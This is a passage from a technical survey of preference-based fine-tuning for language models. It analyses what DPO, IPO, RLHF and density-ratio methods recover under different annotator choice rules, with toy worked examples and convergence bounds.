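log p*(y) = β [log π(y) − log π0(y)] + C

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · p*(y)^(1/β)

At β = 1, DPO then multiplies the annotator's distribution by the reference model's. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this formula in their one-dimensional setting at β = 1, 4 and 16.

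In the toy case, multiplying (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) and normalising gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the same target as for KL-penalised reward. Whether this is the annotator's own distribution depends on the choice rule. Each row below implies that B beats A and C beats B 73.1% of the time, and that C beats A 88.1% of the time:

| Assumed rule | Implied p* (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| Luce | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) |
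| Luce, with twice as much noise | (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) |
| Relative to the reference model, β = 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| Relative to the reference model, β = 0.5 | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) |

More comparisons between these responses would never distinguish the rows. DPO at β = 1 returns the third row whichever rule the annotators follow. A developer who wants the first row can train log π on the comparisons directly. Dumoulin and colleagues also give a rule whose optimum is proportional to π0^(1−α) · p*^α if annotators follow Luce's rule. This optimum moves from the reference model at α close to 0 to p* at α = 1. In the toy case, however, no value of β makes DPO return the Luce p*.

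Changing the reference model could distinguish the two kinds of rule. If the new model gave all three responses equal probability, an annotator with the third row's p* would prefer C to A only 75% of the time, while a Luce annotator's choices would stay the same. The relative rule is implausible for people if taken literally, because they don't know how probable a text is under π0. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which annotators express only relative improvements and correct for the fluency the responses already have.

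The relative rule is more plausible when developers generate the winners and losers separately. Suppose they draw chosen responses from a distribution p₊ and, independently, rejected ones from p₋. The pair {a, b} then appears with a as the winner at a rate proportional to p₊(a) p₋(b), and with b as the winner at a rate proportional to p₊(b) p₋(a). Dividing one rate by the other gives the odds, and Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted reward is

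r(y) = log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)]

up to a constant. If the rejected responses come from the reference model, DPO at β = 1 returns p₊. Won and colleagues consider chosen responses that come from the reference model and derive the distribution of rejected responses that makes DPO return a desired target. For the target (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) at β = 1, that distribution is (0.784, 0.173, 0.042), which exaggerates the reference model's preference for A.

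Won and colleagues also tried to determine which rule describes real datasets. They trained Mistral-7B on two datasets, once with DPO and once with β log π as the reward, at four values of β. A separate reward model scored the DPO models' responses higher. They conclude that the comparisons describe the change from the reference model to the target rather than the target itself.

The experiment doesn't establish this. Under both rules, DPO approximates π0 · p*^(1/β), with p* defined by Luce's rule, and the alternative approximates p*^(1/β). The higher scores show that the first distribution is a better policy, but that could be true even if every annotator followed Luce's rule. The reference model supplies information about what fluent text looks like, whereas comparisons between fluent responses do little to lower the probability of text that no annotator would see. The entropy estimates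 are consistent with this explanation. On UltraFeedback, the models trained without the reference had entropies of 464 to 696, compared with 375 for the reference model.

### DPO as ratio estimation

A further reading of DPO avoids both the reward and p*. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write its optimum as

π(a)/π(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · [P(a beats b)/P(b beats a)]^(1/β)

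Every term on the right-hand side comes from the reference model or the annotator's choices. In the toy case at β = 1, the ratio of C to A is 0.4 · 7.39 = 2.96 and that of B to A is 0.6 · 2.72 = 1.63. The probability of A is therefore 1/(1 + 1.63 + 2.96) = 0.179, and multiplying it by each ratio gives the probabilities of B and C. These ratios determine the whole policy, so we don't need to compute Z.

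For a pair with winner w and loser l, let R be the model's odds that the loser wins:

R = { [π(l)/π0(l)] / [π(w)/π0(w)] }^β

Training should make R equal to the annotators' odds, R* = P(l beats w)/P(w beats l). Kim and colleagues measure the error with a *Bregman divergence*. For a strictly convex function h, this is the gap at R* between h and its tangent line at R:

h(R*) − h(R) − h′(R)(R* − R)

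The difficulty is that R* is unknown, since a dataset records only who won. But R* appears with R only in the product h′(R) R*, and the average of this product is computable. Weighting an outcome by R* replaces the probability that w wins by the probability that l wins, which is the same as swapping the labels, and swapping the labels turns R into 1/R. Leaving out h(R*), which doesn't depend on the policy, the loss is the average of

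R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Setting h(R) = [R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]/2 gives log(1 + R), the DPO loss. Setting h(R) = (R − 1)² gives R² − 2/R, plus a constant. A sufficiently flexible policy has the same optimum under every such h.

The losses differ in how strongly each pair affects training. Kim and colleagues propose a loss called SBA, whose parameter λ controls the weight on pairs that the model already ranks confidently. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model gives the winner of a pair odds of 10 to 1. The gradient with respect to log R has size 0.09 under DPO and 0.80 under SBA. If the other response wins, the sizes are 0.91 and 7.98. Both losses weight the surprising outcome ten times as heavily as the expected one, so under either loss the gradients cancel on average when the annotator prefers the first response at odds of 10 to 1. But SBA gives both outcomes almost nine times as much weight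 as DPO does, which could make it more sensitive to mislabelled pairs.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from Pythia-2.8B models on a set of dialogues with the responses that annotators had preferred. SBA won 57.0% of these comparisons and DPO 48.5%, and SBA's answers were more varied. They also applied their loss to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, from 53.7% to 55.9%. Changing h would make no difference if training reached the shared optimum, so training with at least one of the losses must stop short of it.

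Most datasets contain only one label per pair. The observed odds are then infinite, and a policy that could fit each pair separately would give the loser zero probability at any β. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues propose IPO, which avoids this by using a squared loss to train the difference in log(π/π0) between winner and loser towards 1/(2β).

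IPO no longer estimates a density in Dumoulin and colleagues' sense. For a pair whose first response wins with probability P, the best difference under IPO is (2P − 1)/(2β), which isn't proportional to the log-odds. In the toy case at β = 0.5, the differences would be 0.46 from A to B, 0.46 from B to C, and 0.76 from A to C. The first two add up to 0.92 rather than 0.76, so no policy achieves all three, and IPO's solution is a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

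### Does preference training imitate the chosen responses?

Xiao and colleagues offer a rival interpretation in which RLHF imitates the responses that annotators chose. They start with a policy proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)) and fit it to the chosen responses by forward KL, which gives the loss

−r(w) + log Σ π0(y) exp(r(y))

The sum runs over all responses. They approximate it with two, giving the winner and the loser weight one half each. Apart from a constant, the result is

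−r(w) + log[exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l))] = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

This is the usual reward-model loss. Reinforcement learning then fits the policy to π0 exp(r) by minimising reverse KL. Xiao and colleagues conclude that at β = 1 the resulting policy matches the distribution of chosen responses.

The approximation changes the answer, however. A formula from Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, makes this easy to check. If both responses come independently from π0, the winners have the distribution

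p_w(y) = 2 π0(y) · Σ π0(y′) P(y beats y′)

where P is one half when the two responses are identical. In the toy case this is (0.355, 0.342, 0.304), so A is still the most common winner, because it appears so often. DPO and RLHF at β = 1 have the optimum (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), where C is the most probable response. Imitating the winners would move the policy much less.

The imitation reading is correct if the rejected responses are independent samples from π0, since the fitted reward is then log(p₊/π0). Xiao and colleagues make this assumption when they derive DPO as a special case. The assumption fails when an annotator picks the better of two samples from the same model, because the rejected responses are then worse on average than samples from π0.

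Their own method, direct imitation learning (DIL), doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model and minimises

−π(w)/π0(w) + ½ [π(l)/π0(l)]²

DIL uses the losers as a stand-in for samples from π0. On the toy comparisons, the best policy under its loss is (0.173, 0.305, 0.523), which is almost the same as DPO's and far from the distribution of winners. DIL's results may therefore come from something other than imitation.

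With Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the chosen summaries 60.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, DIL scored 32.2% on GSM8K, above both DPO and the model before preference training, although three other methods scored higher. The probability of chosen responses also fell less under DIL than under DPO. One plausible reason is that DIL's loss contains π(w)/π0(w) by itself, rather than only its ratio to the loser's value.

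### Comparisons outside language

Mikkola and colleagues study the same estimation problem for statisticians who want to turn an expert's beliefs into a probability distribution. The expert sees two points and says which is more plausible. In their main model, the expert follows Luce's rule with a known amount of noise.

The winners are again a biased sample. If the toy annotator saw A, B and C equally often, the winners would have the distribution (0.197, 0.333, 0.469), which has the same order as p* = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) but is flatter. To recover p*, one would have to multiply the log-ratio of B to A by 1.9 and that of C to B by 2.9. Mikkola and colleagues prove a continuous version of this for points drawn uniformly:

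∇ log p*(x) = τ(x) · ∇ log p_w(x)

The two gradients point in the same direction everywhere, but the factor τ(x) varies with x. They derive τ from the ratios of p* between points, which a model trained on the comparisons can estimate without Z. They then train a diffusion model on the comparisons, correct its estimate of the winners' gradient by τ, and use the result to sample from p*.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons per dimension, the method recovered shapes such as two interlocking crescents. Its error on the crescents, measured as how far probability would have to be moved to match the true distribution, was 0.44, compared with 1.29 for an earlier method. On a 16-dimensional Gaussian, the error fell only from 5.50 to 5.00. Mikkola and colleagues point out that if pairs are drawn too broadly in high dimensions, both points usually fall where p* is close to zero, and comparing them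 reveals little about where the probability lies.

Mikkola and colleagues also asked the language model Claude 3 Haiku 220 questions about which of two houses was more typical of California. The estimated distribution resembled real housing data in several respects, including incomes and the number of rooms. This suggests that the method works when the answers don't come from a simulated Luce annotator, but nobody knows the model's true beliefs, so the match with real houses is only indirect evidence. The estimate also relies on an assumed noise level. The paper notes that recovering p* exactly requires knowing both the type and the amount of noise, and a wrong noise level makes the estimate too peaked or too flat, as in the second row of the table of choice rules.

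## What is learned when annotators do not choose as the model assumes?

The implicit preference distribution p* exists only if some set of weights reproduces the annotators' choices. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward whether or not such weights exist, and the fit returns a number for every response either way. We can work out what this number measures if both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution μ. Let W(a) be the probability that annotators prefer a to a random response b from μ, where a response beats itself half of the time:

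W(a) = Σ μ(b) P(a beats b)

At the minimum of the comparison loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

Σ μ(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = W(a)

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response. So if the reward model is flexible enough and the minimum is finite, a response with a higher average win rate W, which voting theorists call a Borda score, has a higher fitted reward however the annotators choose. The Bradley–Terry formula determines only the size of the gaps between rewards.

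### How well does the formula fit real votes?

Large tests of the formula on human choices are rare. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. The site gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. If these factors apply to the log-odds, a predicted win rate of 60% between two versions should be about 64%. Bakshi and colleagues explain that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved the error and barely changed the leaderboard order.

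These scores describe models, whereas a reward model scores single responses. The formula can fail for models even if it holds for every pair of responses, because a model's win rate is an average over prompts. If one model's reward is 0.5 higher on every prompt, it wins 62% of the votes. If the gap averages 0.5 but varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, it wins about 58%. The gap between near-copies probably varies less, which would make votes between them more decisive.

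Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Under Luce's rule, adding a third answer doesn't change the odds between the other two. But when language-model judges chose among three answers, two of them nearly identical, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled when choices were pooled over prompts. This effect was weaker within a single prompt. The Arena votes therefore show that the formula has a moderate misfit when applied to models, but they don't establish how well it fits choices between individual responses.

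### Several annotators pooled as one

Preference datasets usually combine the choices of many people. Suppose annotator i follows Luce's rule with distribution pᵢ and makes a share wᵢ of the comparisons. The pooled choice probability is

P(a beats b) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(a) / [pᵢ(a) + pᵢ(b)]

A single annotator whose distribution is the mixture Σ wᵢ pᵢ would choose differently. Their choice probability is also an average of the individual ones, but with weights proportional to wᵢ · [pᵢ(a) + pᵢ(b)], so people who find at least one of the two responses attractive count for more. In pooled data, people who dislike both responses count as much as people who like one of them.

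Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A version with three temperatures shows the arithmetic:

| Distribution | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who likes iced coffee | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Annotator who likes hot coffee | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.900 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.4505 | 0.099 | 0.4505 |
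| Fitted to their pooled choices | 0.313 | 0.374 | 0.313 |

The iced-coffee drinker prefers iced to lukewarm 90% of the time and the hot-coffee drinker does so 1% of the time, so lukewarm wins 54.5% of the pooled comparisons. Lukewarm beats hot by the same margin, and iced and hot tie. A Bradley–Terry reward reproduces all these rates exactly, so no test of fit on these choices would reveal that there are two annotators. Fine-tuning then exaggerates the preference for lukewarm coffee, which the target serves 75% of the time if β = 0.1 and the reference model serves the three temperatures equally often.

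Dumoulin and colleagues simulated this on a continuous scale of coffee temperature. They reused the two-peaked distribution from their test of reward modelling but assigned each peak to a separate annotator. The fitted model missed both peaks and favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. Lukewarm coffee has the highest average win rate because each annotator strongly prefers it to the opposite extreme, and a café that could serve only one temperature might reasonably choose it. The two-peaked mixture gives each annotator their favourite 45% of the time and their least favourite equally often.

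The same thing happened with language models trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Dumoulin and colleagues used two models as annotators, one trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. They drew pairs from a third model, trained on all lengths below 50 tokens, and fine-tuned it on the annotators' choices. When a randomly chosen annotator judged each pair, the fine-tuned model generated medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model. When a single annotator whose distribution was a mixture of the two judged every pair, the fine-tuned model learned to generate both short and long sentences.

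Developers can reduce the problem by recording who made each choice, or by using traits such as age or location if these predict what people prefer. Without this information, Dumoulin and colleagues tried fitting two copies of the starting model together, with tiny random differences between them and the pooled formula as the choice rule. The copies recovered the two annotators' distributions in the coffee example, but the method failed on the sentence-length task. It also requires knowing the number of groups in advance.

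*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more responses. The coffee result doesn't contradict the theorem, because it assumed exactly two annotators who follow Luce's rule. With three responses, two such annotators have five unknowns (two ratios each, plus the split of choices between them), but comparisons supply only three probabilities. With five responses there are nine unknowns and ten probabilities, so the number of unknowns no longer rules out solving for them.

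### Text length

In the sentence experiment, the annotators followed the length-normalised rule, which compares average log-probabilities per token. The annotator trained on long sentences would prefer a short sentence to a long one 97% of the time under the plain Luce rule, but 5% of the time under the length-normalised rule.

A model that almost never writes short sentences can still prefer them under Luce's rule, because the rule compares the probabilities of two individual texts, and there are vastly more long texts than short ones. Suppose that each token has a log-probability of −3, and that stopping after only 15 tokens lowers the total by another 45. A 40-token sentence then has a log-probability of −120, and a 15-token sentence has −90. The annotator model would write a 15-token sentence only once in e⁴⁵ attempts, but each such sentence is e³⁰ times as probable as any particular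 40-token one, so it is chosen in almost every comparison. The length-normalised rule compares log-probabilities per token, which are −3 for the long sentence and −6 for the short one, so the short one is chosen with probability σ(−3), or 4.7%.

Dumoulin and colleagues cite evidence that real annotators slightly prefer longer responses, so a developer who used log π as the reward would be assuming the wrong rule for how annotators choose. If people judged only quality, the fitted policy would have to give equal probability to a short response and a long one that were equally good. Since there are far more long texts, nearly all of its responses would be long. DPO avoids this error because its reward is β · log(π/π0). If people are indifferent between all responses, its optimum is the reference model, so response lengths do not change.

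### Cyclic preferences

Preferences are cyclic if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose each of these happens with the same probability P. A reward that reproduced the choices would have to satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = r(B) − r(C) = r(C) − r(A) = log[P/(1 − P)]

The three differences add up to zero, so each is zero and P = 1/2. For any other P, no reward reproduces the choices. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) uses this example to show that Bradley–Terry methods cannot represent some preferences. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the three responses have the same average win rate, so their fitted rewards are equal and DPO returns the reference model, even if P is 0.99.

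If some pairs are more common than others, the ranking depends on which ones. Let P = 0.9, and suppose annotators compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs. The best fit gives A a reward of 0.83, C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.83. It ranks A above C and C above B, although annotators choose C over A and B over C nine times out of ten.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. A language model's choices can also look cyclic if it switches between several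 consistent orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recovers such orderings with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

It is hard to know how common cycles are among people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates don't refute the Bradley–Terry model, because random noise also produces cycles. An annotator with the toy rewards who judges each of the three pairs once produces a cycle 12.7% of the time.

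Researchers need many judgments of the same pair to separate real cycles from noise. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, constructs a test that can provide evidence that there are no cycles, and points out that failing to detect them is not such evidence. The simulations use 100 to 900 judgments of every pair, whereas most preference datasets contain one.

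*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses models that can represent cyclic preferences. These models replace the difference in rewards with a score s(a, b) for each pair, where s(b, a) = −s(a, b). Such a score predicts choices but doesn't assign a weight to each response, so it doesn't define a target distribution.

### Learning from responses labelled good or bad

Higuchi and Suzuki avoid choice models by using different data. Their method, direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), needs individual responses with the label "good" or "bad" instead of pairs. Good responses have distribution p₊, which is the target, and bad ones have distribution p₋. The method assumes that the responses came from the reference model, and that the same share t of them is good for every prompt:

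π0(y) = t · p₊(y) + (1 − t) · p₋(y)

By Bayes' rule, p₊(y) = π0(y) · P(good | y)/t. This is the Bayesian posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe, except that here annotators have actually judged whether responses are acceptable. If they approve of A 10% of the time, B 50% of the time and C always, then t = 0.4 and p₊ = (0.125, 0.375, 0.5).

DDRO estimates the ratio p₋/p₊. Solving the assumption for this ratio and putting the policy in place of p₊ gives

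g(y) = [π0(y)/π(y) − t] / (1 − t)

Training minimises a Bregman divergence between g and the true ratio, which requires only averages over the good and the bad responses. For the logistic version with t = 1/2, the loss is, up to a constant,

−(average of log π(y) over good responses) − (average of log[2π0(y) − π(y)] over bad responses)

Both terms are cross-entropies. One fits the policy π to the good responses, and the other fits 2π0 − π to the bad ones. When π = p₊, 2π0 − π equals p₋.

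Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is *consistent*, meaning that if the model family contains p₊, the policy converges to it as the numbers of good and bad responses grow. The guarantee covers convergence to p₊, not recovery of pairwise preferences. Suppose a developer takes pairs of responses from the reference model and labels each winner good and each loser bad. The assumption then holds with t = 1/2, and p₊ is the distribution of winners. With the cyclic annotator and a uniform reference model, each response wins equally often, so DDRO returns the reference model, as DPO does.

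The guarantee is also very weak for long texts. The error bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller set of responses, but it contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest probability of any good response. A response of 100 tokens, each with a log-probability of −3, has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰.

Higuchi and Suzuki also found that the gradient of this loss spikes during training. At t = 1/2, a bad response contributes ∇log π multiplied by π/(2π0 − π), a coefficient that grows without limit as π approaches 2π0. They stabilised training by applying log σ to each response's loss.

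Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that this change invalidates the consistency proof. Their own method, relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO), uses the same labels and has the same target, but estimates p₊/π0. This ratio can't exceed 1/t, because π0(y) is at least t · p₊(y). With T = log(π/π0), the losses are

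good response: (1 + t) · log(1 + exp(T)) − T

bad response: (1 − t) · log(1 + exp(T))

Training on a good response raises its probability only until it reaches 1/t times the reference probability, and the coefficient of ∇log π never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The RDRO bound doesn't contain 1/m², but it limits the average of (π(y) − p₊(y))² over good responses, which can be tiny even for a terrible policy. If neither distribution gives any response a probability above 0.001, this error is at most one in a million. Ignoring constants, a bound of order 1/√n is tighter than that only with more than 10¹² labelled responses.

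Takahashi and colleagues call p₊ the "true human preference", by which they mean the distribution that an annotator's labels define. In one of their two datasets, UF-G, the annotator was GPT-3.5. On UF-G, RDRO raised Llama-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval to 17.3%, compared with 15.7% for DDRO and 9.3% for KTO, an older method for single labels. The other dataset came from pairs, so they could include DPO, which trained on the original pairs:

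| Model | KTO | DDRO | RDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-3B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3B | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-8B | 13.9% | 17.3% | 17.1% | 16.0% |

DPO did better than all three single-label methods on both Qwen models and worse than all three on Llama-3B. On Llama-8B it beat KTO but not DDRO or RDRO. In Higuchi and Suzuki's tests on split pairs, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval at all four model sizes (59.7% to 55.6% with LLaMA 7B, for example), but the two were nearly equal on school mathematics. Single labels are a workable substitute for pairs, but these results don't show that the gains come from dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption. The share of good responses probably varies between prompts, contrary to the methods' assumption, although RDRO's results were not sensitive to the value of t.

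### When all the labels for a pair agree

If every label for a pair favours the same response, the comparison loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows. The optimal policy then never gives the losing response, however large the weight β on the KL penalty is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues stress that the penalty therefore no longer keeps the policy near the reference model.

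Labels are often unanimous only because there are few of them. If people prefer a to b 80% of the time, three labels all favour a with probability 51%, and a single label is always unanimous. People also don't reliably repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of cases if they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% if slightly better.

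Regularisation gives RLHF some protection by keeping the reward model's gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Predicting a winner with 99.3% confidence requires a reward gap of 5, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by e⁵⁰.

IPO, the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, uses the average win rate W itself as the reward:

maximise (average of W(y) over π) − β · KL(π || π0)

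The target is therefore π0(y) · exp(W(y)/β)/Z. Because W lies between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β). Suppose there are only two responses, equally common in the comparisons and under the reference model, and annotators always prefer a to b. Then W is 3/4 for a and 1/4 for b, and the probability of a under the target is σ(1/(2β)). This probability is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, whereas under DPO's optimum it is 1 in all three cases.

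Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses with one comparison per pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO converged to always answering A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. They did not test IPO on language models.

W exists whatever rule annotators follow, so IPO has a well-defined target even for cyclic preferences. But W depends on which responses annotators compared. In the cycle with P = 0.9, suppose half of the comparison responses are B and a quarter each are A and C. W is then 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. A has the highest W only because B, which it usually beats, is common among the comparison responses.

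In a further test with four responses, one response beats each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured this response, but DPO favoured one that beats one rival 99% of the time and the other two only 25% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate. However, if all pairs are equally common, minimising the DPO loss would not lead to that choice, because the fitted reward then ranks responses by average win rate, which is 75% for IPO's favourite and 50% for DPO's. With the uniform reference model they used, DPO and IPO would agree on the best response if training reached the exact optimum. They would differ only in the size of the reward gaps, which are unlimited under the Bradley–Terry formula and at most 1 under IPO.

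## How many comparisons does it take to recover the target?

If annotators choose as the model assumes and compare every pair of responses infinitely many times, fitting their choices recovers the implicit distribution p*. With only n comparisons, the fitted policy approximates some distribution, and a theorem about this policy requires specifying which one and how the distance between them shrinks as n grows.

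### Close to what?

Most theorems about RLHF assume a true reward and compare the trained policy with the best policy for that reward. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls this justification "a tautology", because it doesn't show whether the objective was worth maximising. The paper instead assumes that an ideal language model exists before anyone writes down an objective, and that annotators' choices depend on its probabilities. It proves that training converges to that model.

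The two approaches are closer than this suggests, because a policy whose J is within ε of the maximum is within ε/β of the target p = π0 · exp(r/β)/Z in reverse KL. Theorems about J therefore also prove convergence to a distribution, but they give no independent reason for wanting p. *Beyond RLHF* gives one only by assuming that annotators' choices reveal the model they want, and Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption may be false.

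### The choice rule and the coverage coefficient

The ideal model in *Beyond RLHF* is an implicit preference distribution p* with an extra parameter γ > 0:

P(a beats b) = p*(a)^γ / [p*(a)^γ + p*(b)^γ]

With γ = 1 this is Luce's rule, and a smaller γ means noisier choices. The reward that fits the choices is γ log p*(y) plus a constant.

The theorems assume that γ is known, but comparisons alone don't determine it because they don't show how noisy the choices are. If the toy annotator has γ = 0.5 and the developer assumes γ = 1, the policy converges to a distribution that is too flat, and its forward KL from the truth stays at 0.116 no matter how large n is.

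They also make three assumptions. The first is that p* belongs to a finite class of N policies. The second is that, for every policy in the class, log π(y) stays within some bound M of its average over the compared responses. The third concerns coverage. Annotators' choices reveal a policy's errors on the responses they compared, which come from a distribution μ, often the reference model. But the errors that matter are those on responses that p* would produce. Let e(y) be log π(y) − log p*(y), minus the average of this difference over μ. The *coverage coefficient* κ is the smallest number for which every policy in the class satisfies

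(average of e² over p*) ≤ κ · (average of e² over μ)

In the toy case with γ = 1 and comparisons between samples from the reference model, κ is at most 2.75. If the reference probabilities were (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), so that the best response almost never appeared, κ could be as high as 665. Standard large-sample theory shows the effect on the number of comparisons. The expected forward KL after maximum-likelihood fitting is about 3/n with the original reference model and 394/n with the other one. Reaching a forward KL of 0.01 therefore takes roughly 300 comparisons in one case and 39,000 in the other. (With direct samples from p*, the expected value would be 1/n.)

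### Where the 1/n comes from

The simplest of the three methods in *Beyond RLHF* is preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE). It trains the policy on the usual comparison loss with γ log π(y) as the reward, which is DPO without the reference model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

KL(p* || π) ≤ constant · (κ/γ²) · log(N/δ)/n

The proof first bounds the mean squared error of the fitted probabilities for the annotators' choices. Because the class is finite, this error is at most 4 log(N/δ)/n on pairs like those in the data. Inverting the logistic function turns this into a bound on errors in log-probability. This step weakens the bound considerably when one response nearly always wins, because the function is then so flat that a large error in log-probability barely changes the choice probability. The coefficient κ extends the bound from μ to p*.

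The last step turns squared errors into a KL divergence. Writing t for π(y)/p*(y), whose average over p* is 1,

KL(p* || π) = average over p* of (t − 1 − log t)

For t near 1, the expression in brackets is about (log t)²/2, so the KL divergence is about half the mean squared error in log-probability and shrinks at the same rate, 1/n. An earlier proof by Agarwal and colleagues bounded the KL divergence by the square root of the mean squared error, which gives only the slower rate 1/√n. If the typical error in log-probability is 0.01, the KL divergence is about 0.00005, but the square-root bound is 0.01.

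The guaranteed rate is slower when error is measured as a difference in probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of order 1/n guarantees a total variation distance of at most order 1/√n, so reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

The other two methods fit a reward model first. Preference distillation trains the policy's choice probabilities to match those of the reward model. It resembles REBEL, which instead trains differences in log(π/π0) to match differences in reward. The reverse-KL method, which resembles RLHF, trains the policy on its own responses to approximate exp(r/γ)/Z. In the table, Nᵣ is the number of reward models in the class, and κᵣ is the coverage coefficient for the policies those models define.

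| Method | Resembles | Bound on KL(p* ‖ π), up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| PMLE | DPO | κ log N/(γ²n) |
| Preference distillation | REBEL | κ log N/(γ²n) |
| Reverse KL | RLHF | log N/n + κᵣ log Nᵣ/(γ²n) |

In the reverse-KL method, only the reward model learns from the compared responses, so only its error is multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The policy then trains on responses it generates itself. If scoring a response is easier than writing one, Nᵣ is much smaller than N. If γ = 1, both coverage coefficients are 100, log N is 10,000 and log Nᵣ is 100, the bounds are proportional to 1,000,000/n for PMLE and 20,000/n for reverse KL. Distillation can also improve on PMLE if the policy learns from a stronger model's responses, because log N is then multiplied by the stronger model's coefficient.

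*Beyond RLHF* overstates this result by presenting it as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO, because a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The proof also assumes that the policy matches the reward model's distribution exactly on every training prompt. The failures that Dymetman and GX-Chen and colleagues observed occur in fitting the policy to that distribution.

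### How large are the constants?

The constant in the bounds depends only on M and γ, but it grows exponentially. For PMLE it is roughly

2 · exp(8M + 4γM)

In the toy case, M must be at least 1.3. For a class of 1,000 policies, the theorem then guarantees a forward KL of 0.01 with 95% confidence after about 30 billion comparisons, whereas the large-sample estimate was 300.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful for text. The log-probability of a 53-token summary can easily differ from the average by 50, or about one per token. With M = 50 and γ = 0.01, the factor multiplying κ · log(N/δ)/n exceeds 10¹⁷⁸. *Beyond RLHF* leaves the problem of exponential dependence to future work and suggests that assuming a good reference model might reduce it.

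*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons between samples from the reference model. In the worst case, the forward KL is at least of order κ/n once n is large enough that κ/n is below 1/d², where d is the number of possible responses. So neither the 1/n rate nor the dependence on κ can be improved in general. In the paper's example, the target is nearly uniform, but the reference model gives almost all its probability to one response. The coverage coefficient then grows exponentially with the difference in log-probability between the target and the reference model. The factor exp(8M) is separate from κ, however, and the toy case suggests that most of it comes from a loose proof.

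Ranking responses correctly is a more modest aim. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for any threshold k, the share of pairs that the fitted reward ranks correctly is at least the share with a true reward gap of k or more, minus an error term. The error term shrinks as n grows and is proportional to 1/(k²λ), where λ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. Halving k to cover closer pairs quadruples the error term, so closer pairs need a larger n. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities, the reward gap and the connectivity, to analyse datasets in which one response of each pair is the best of N samples.

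### The bias of standard RLHF

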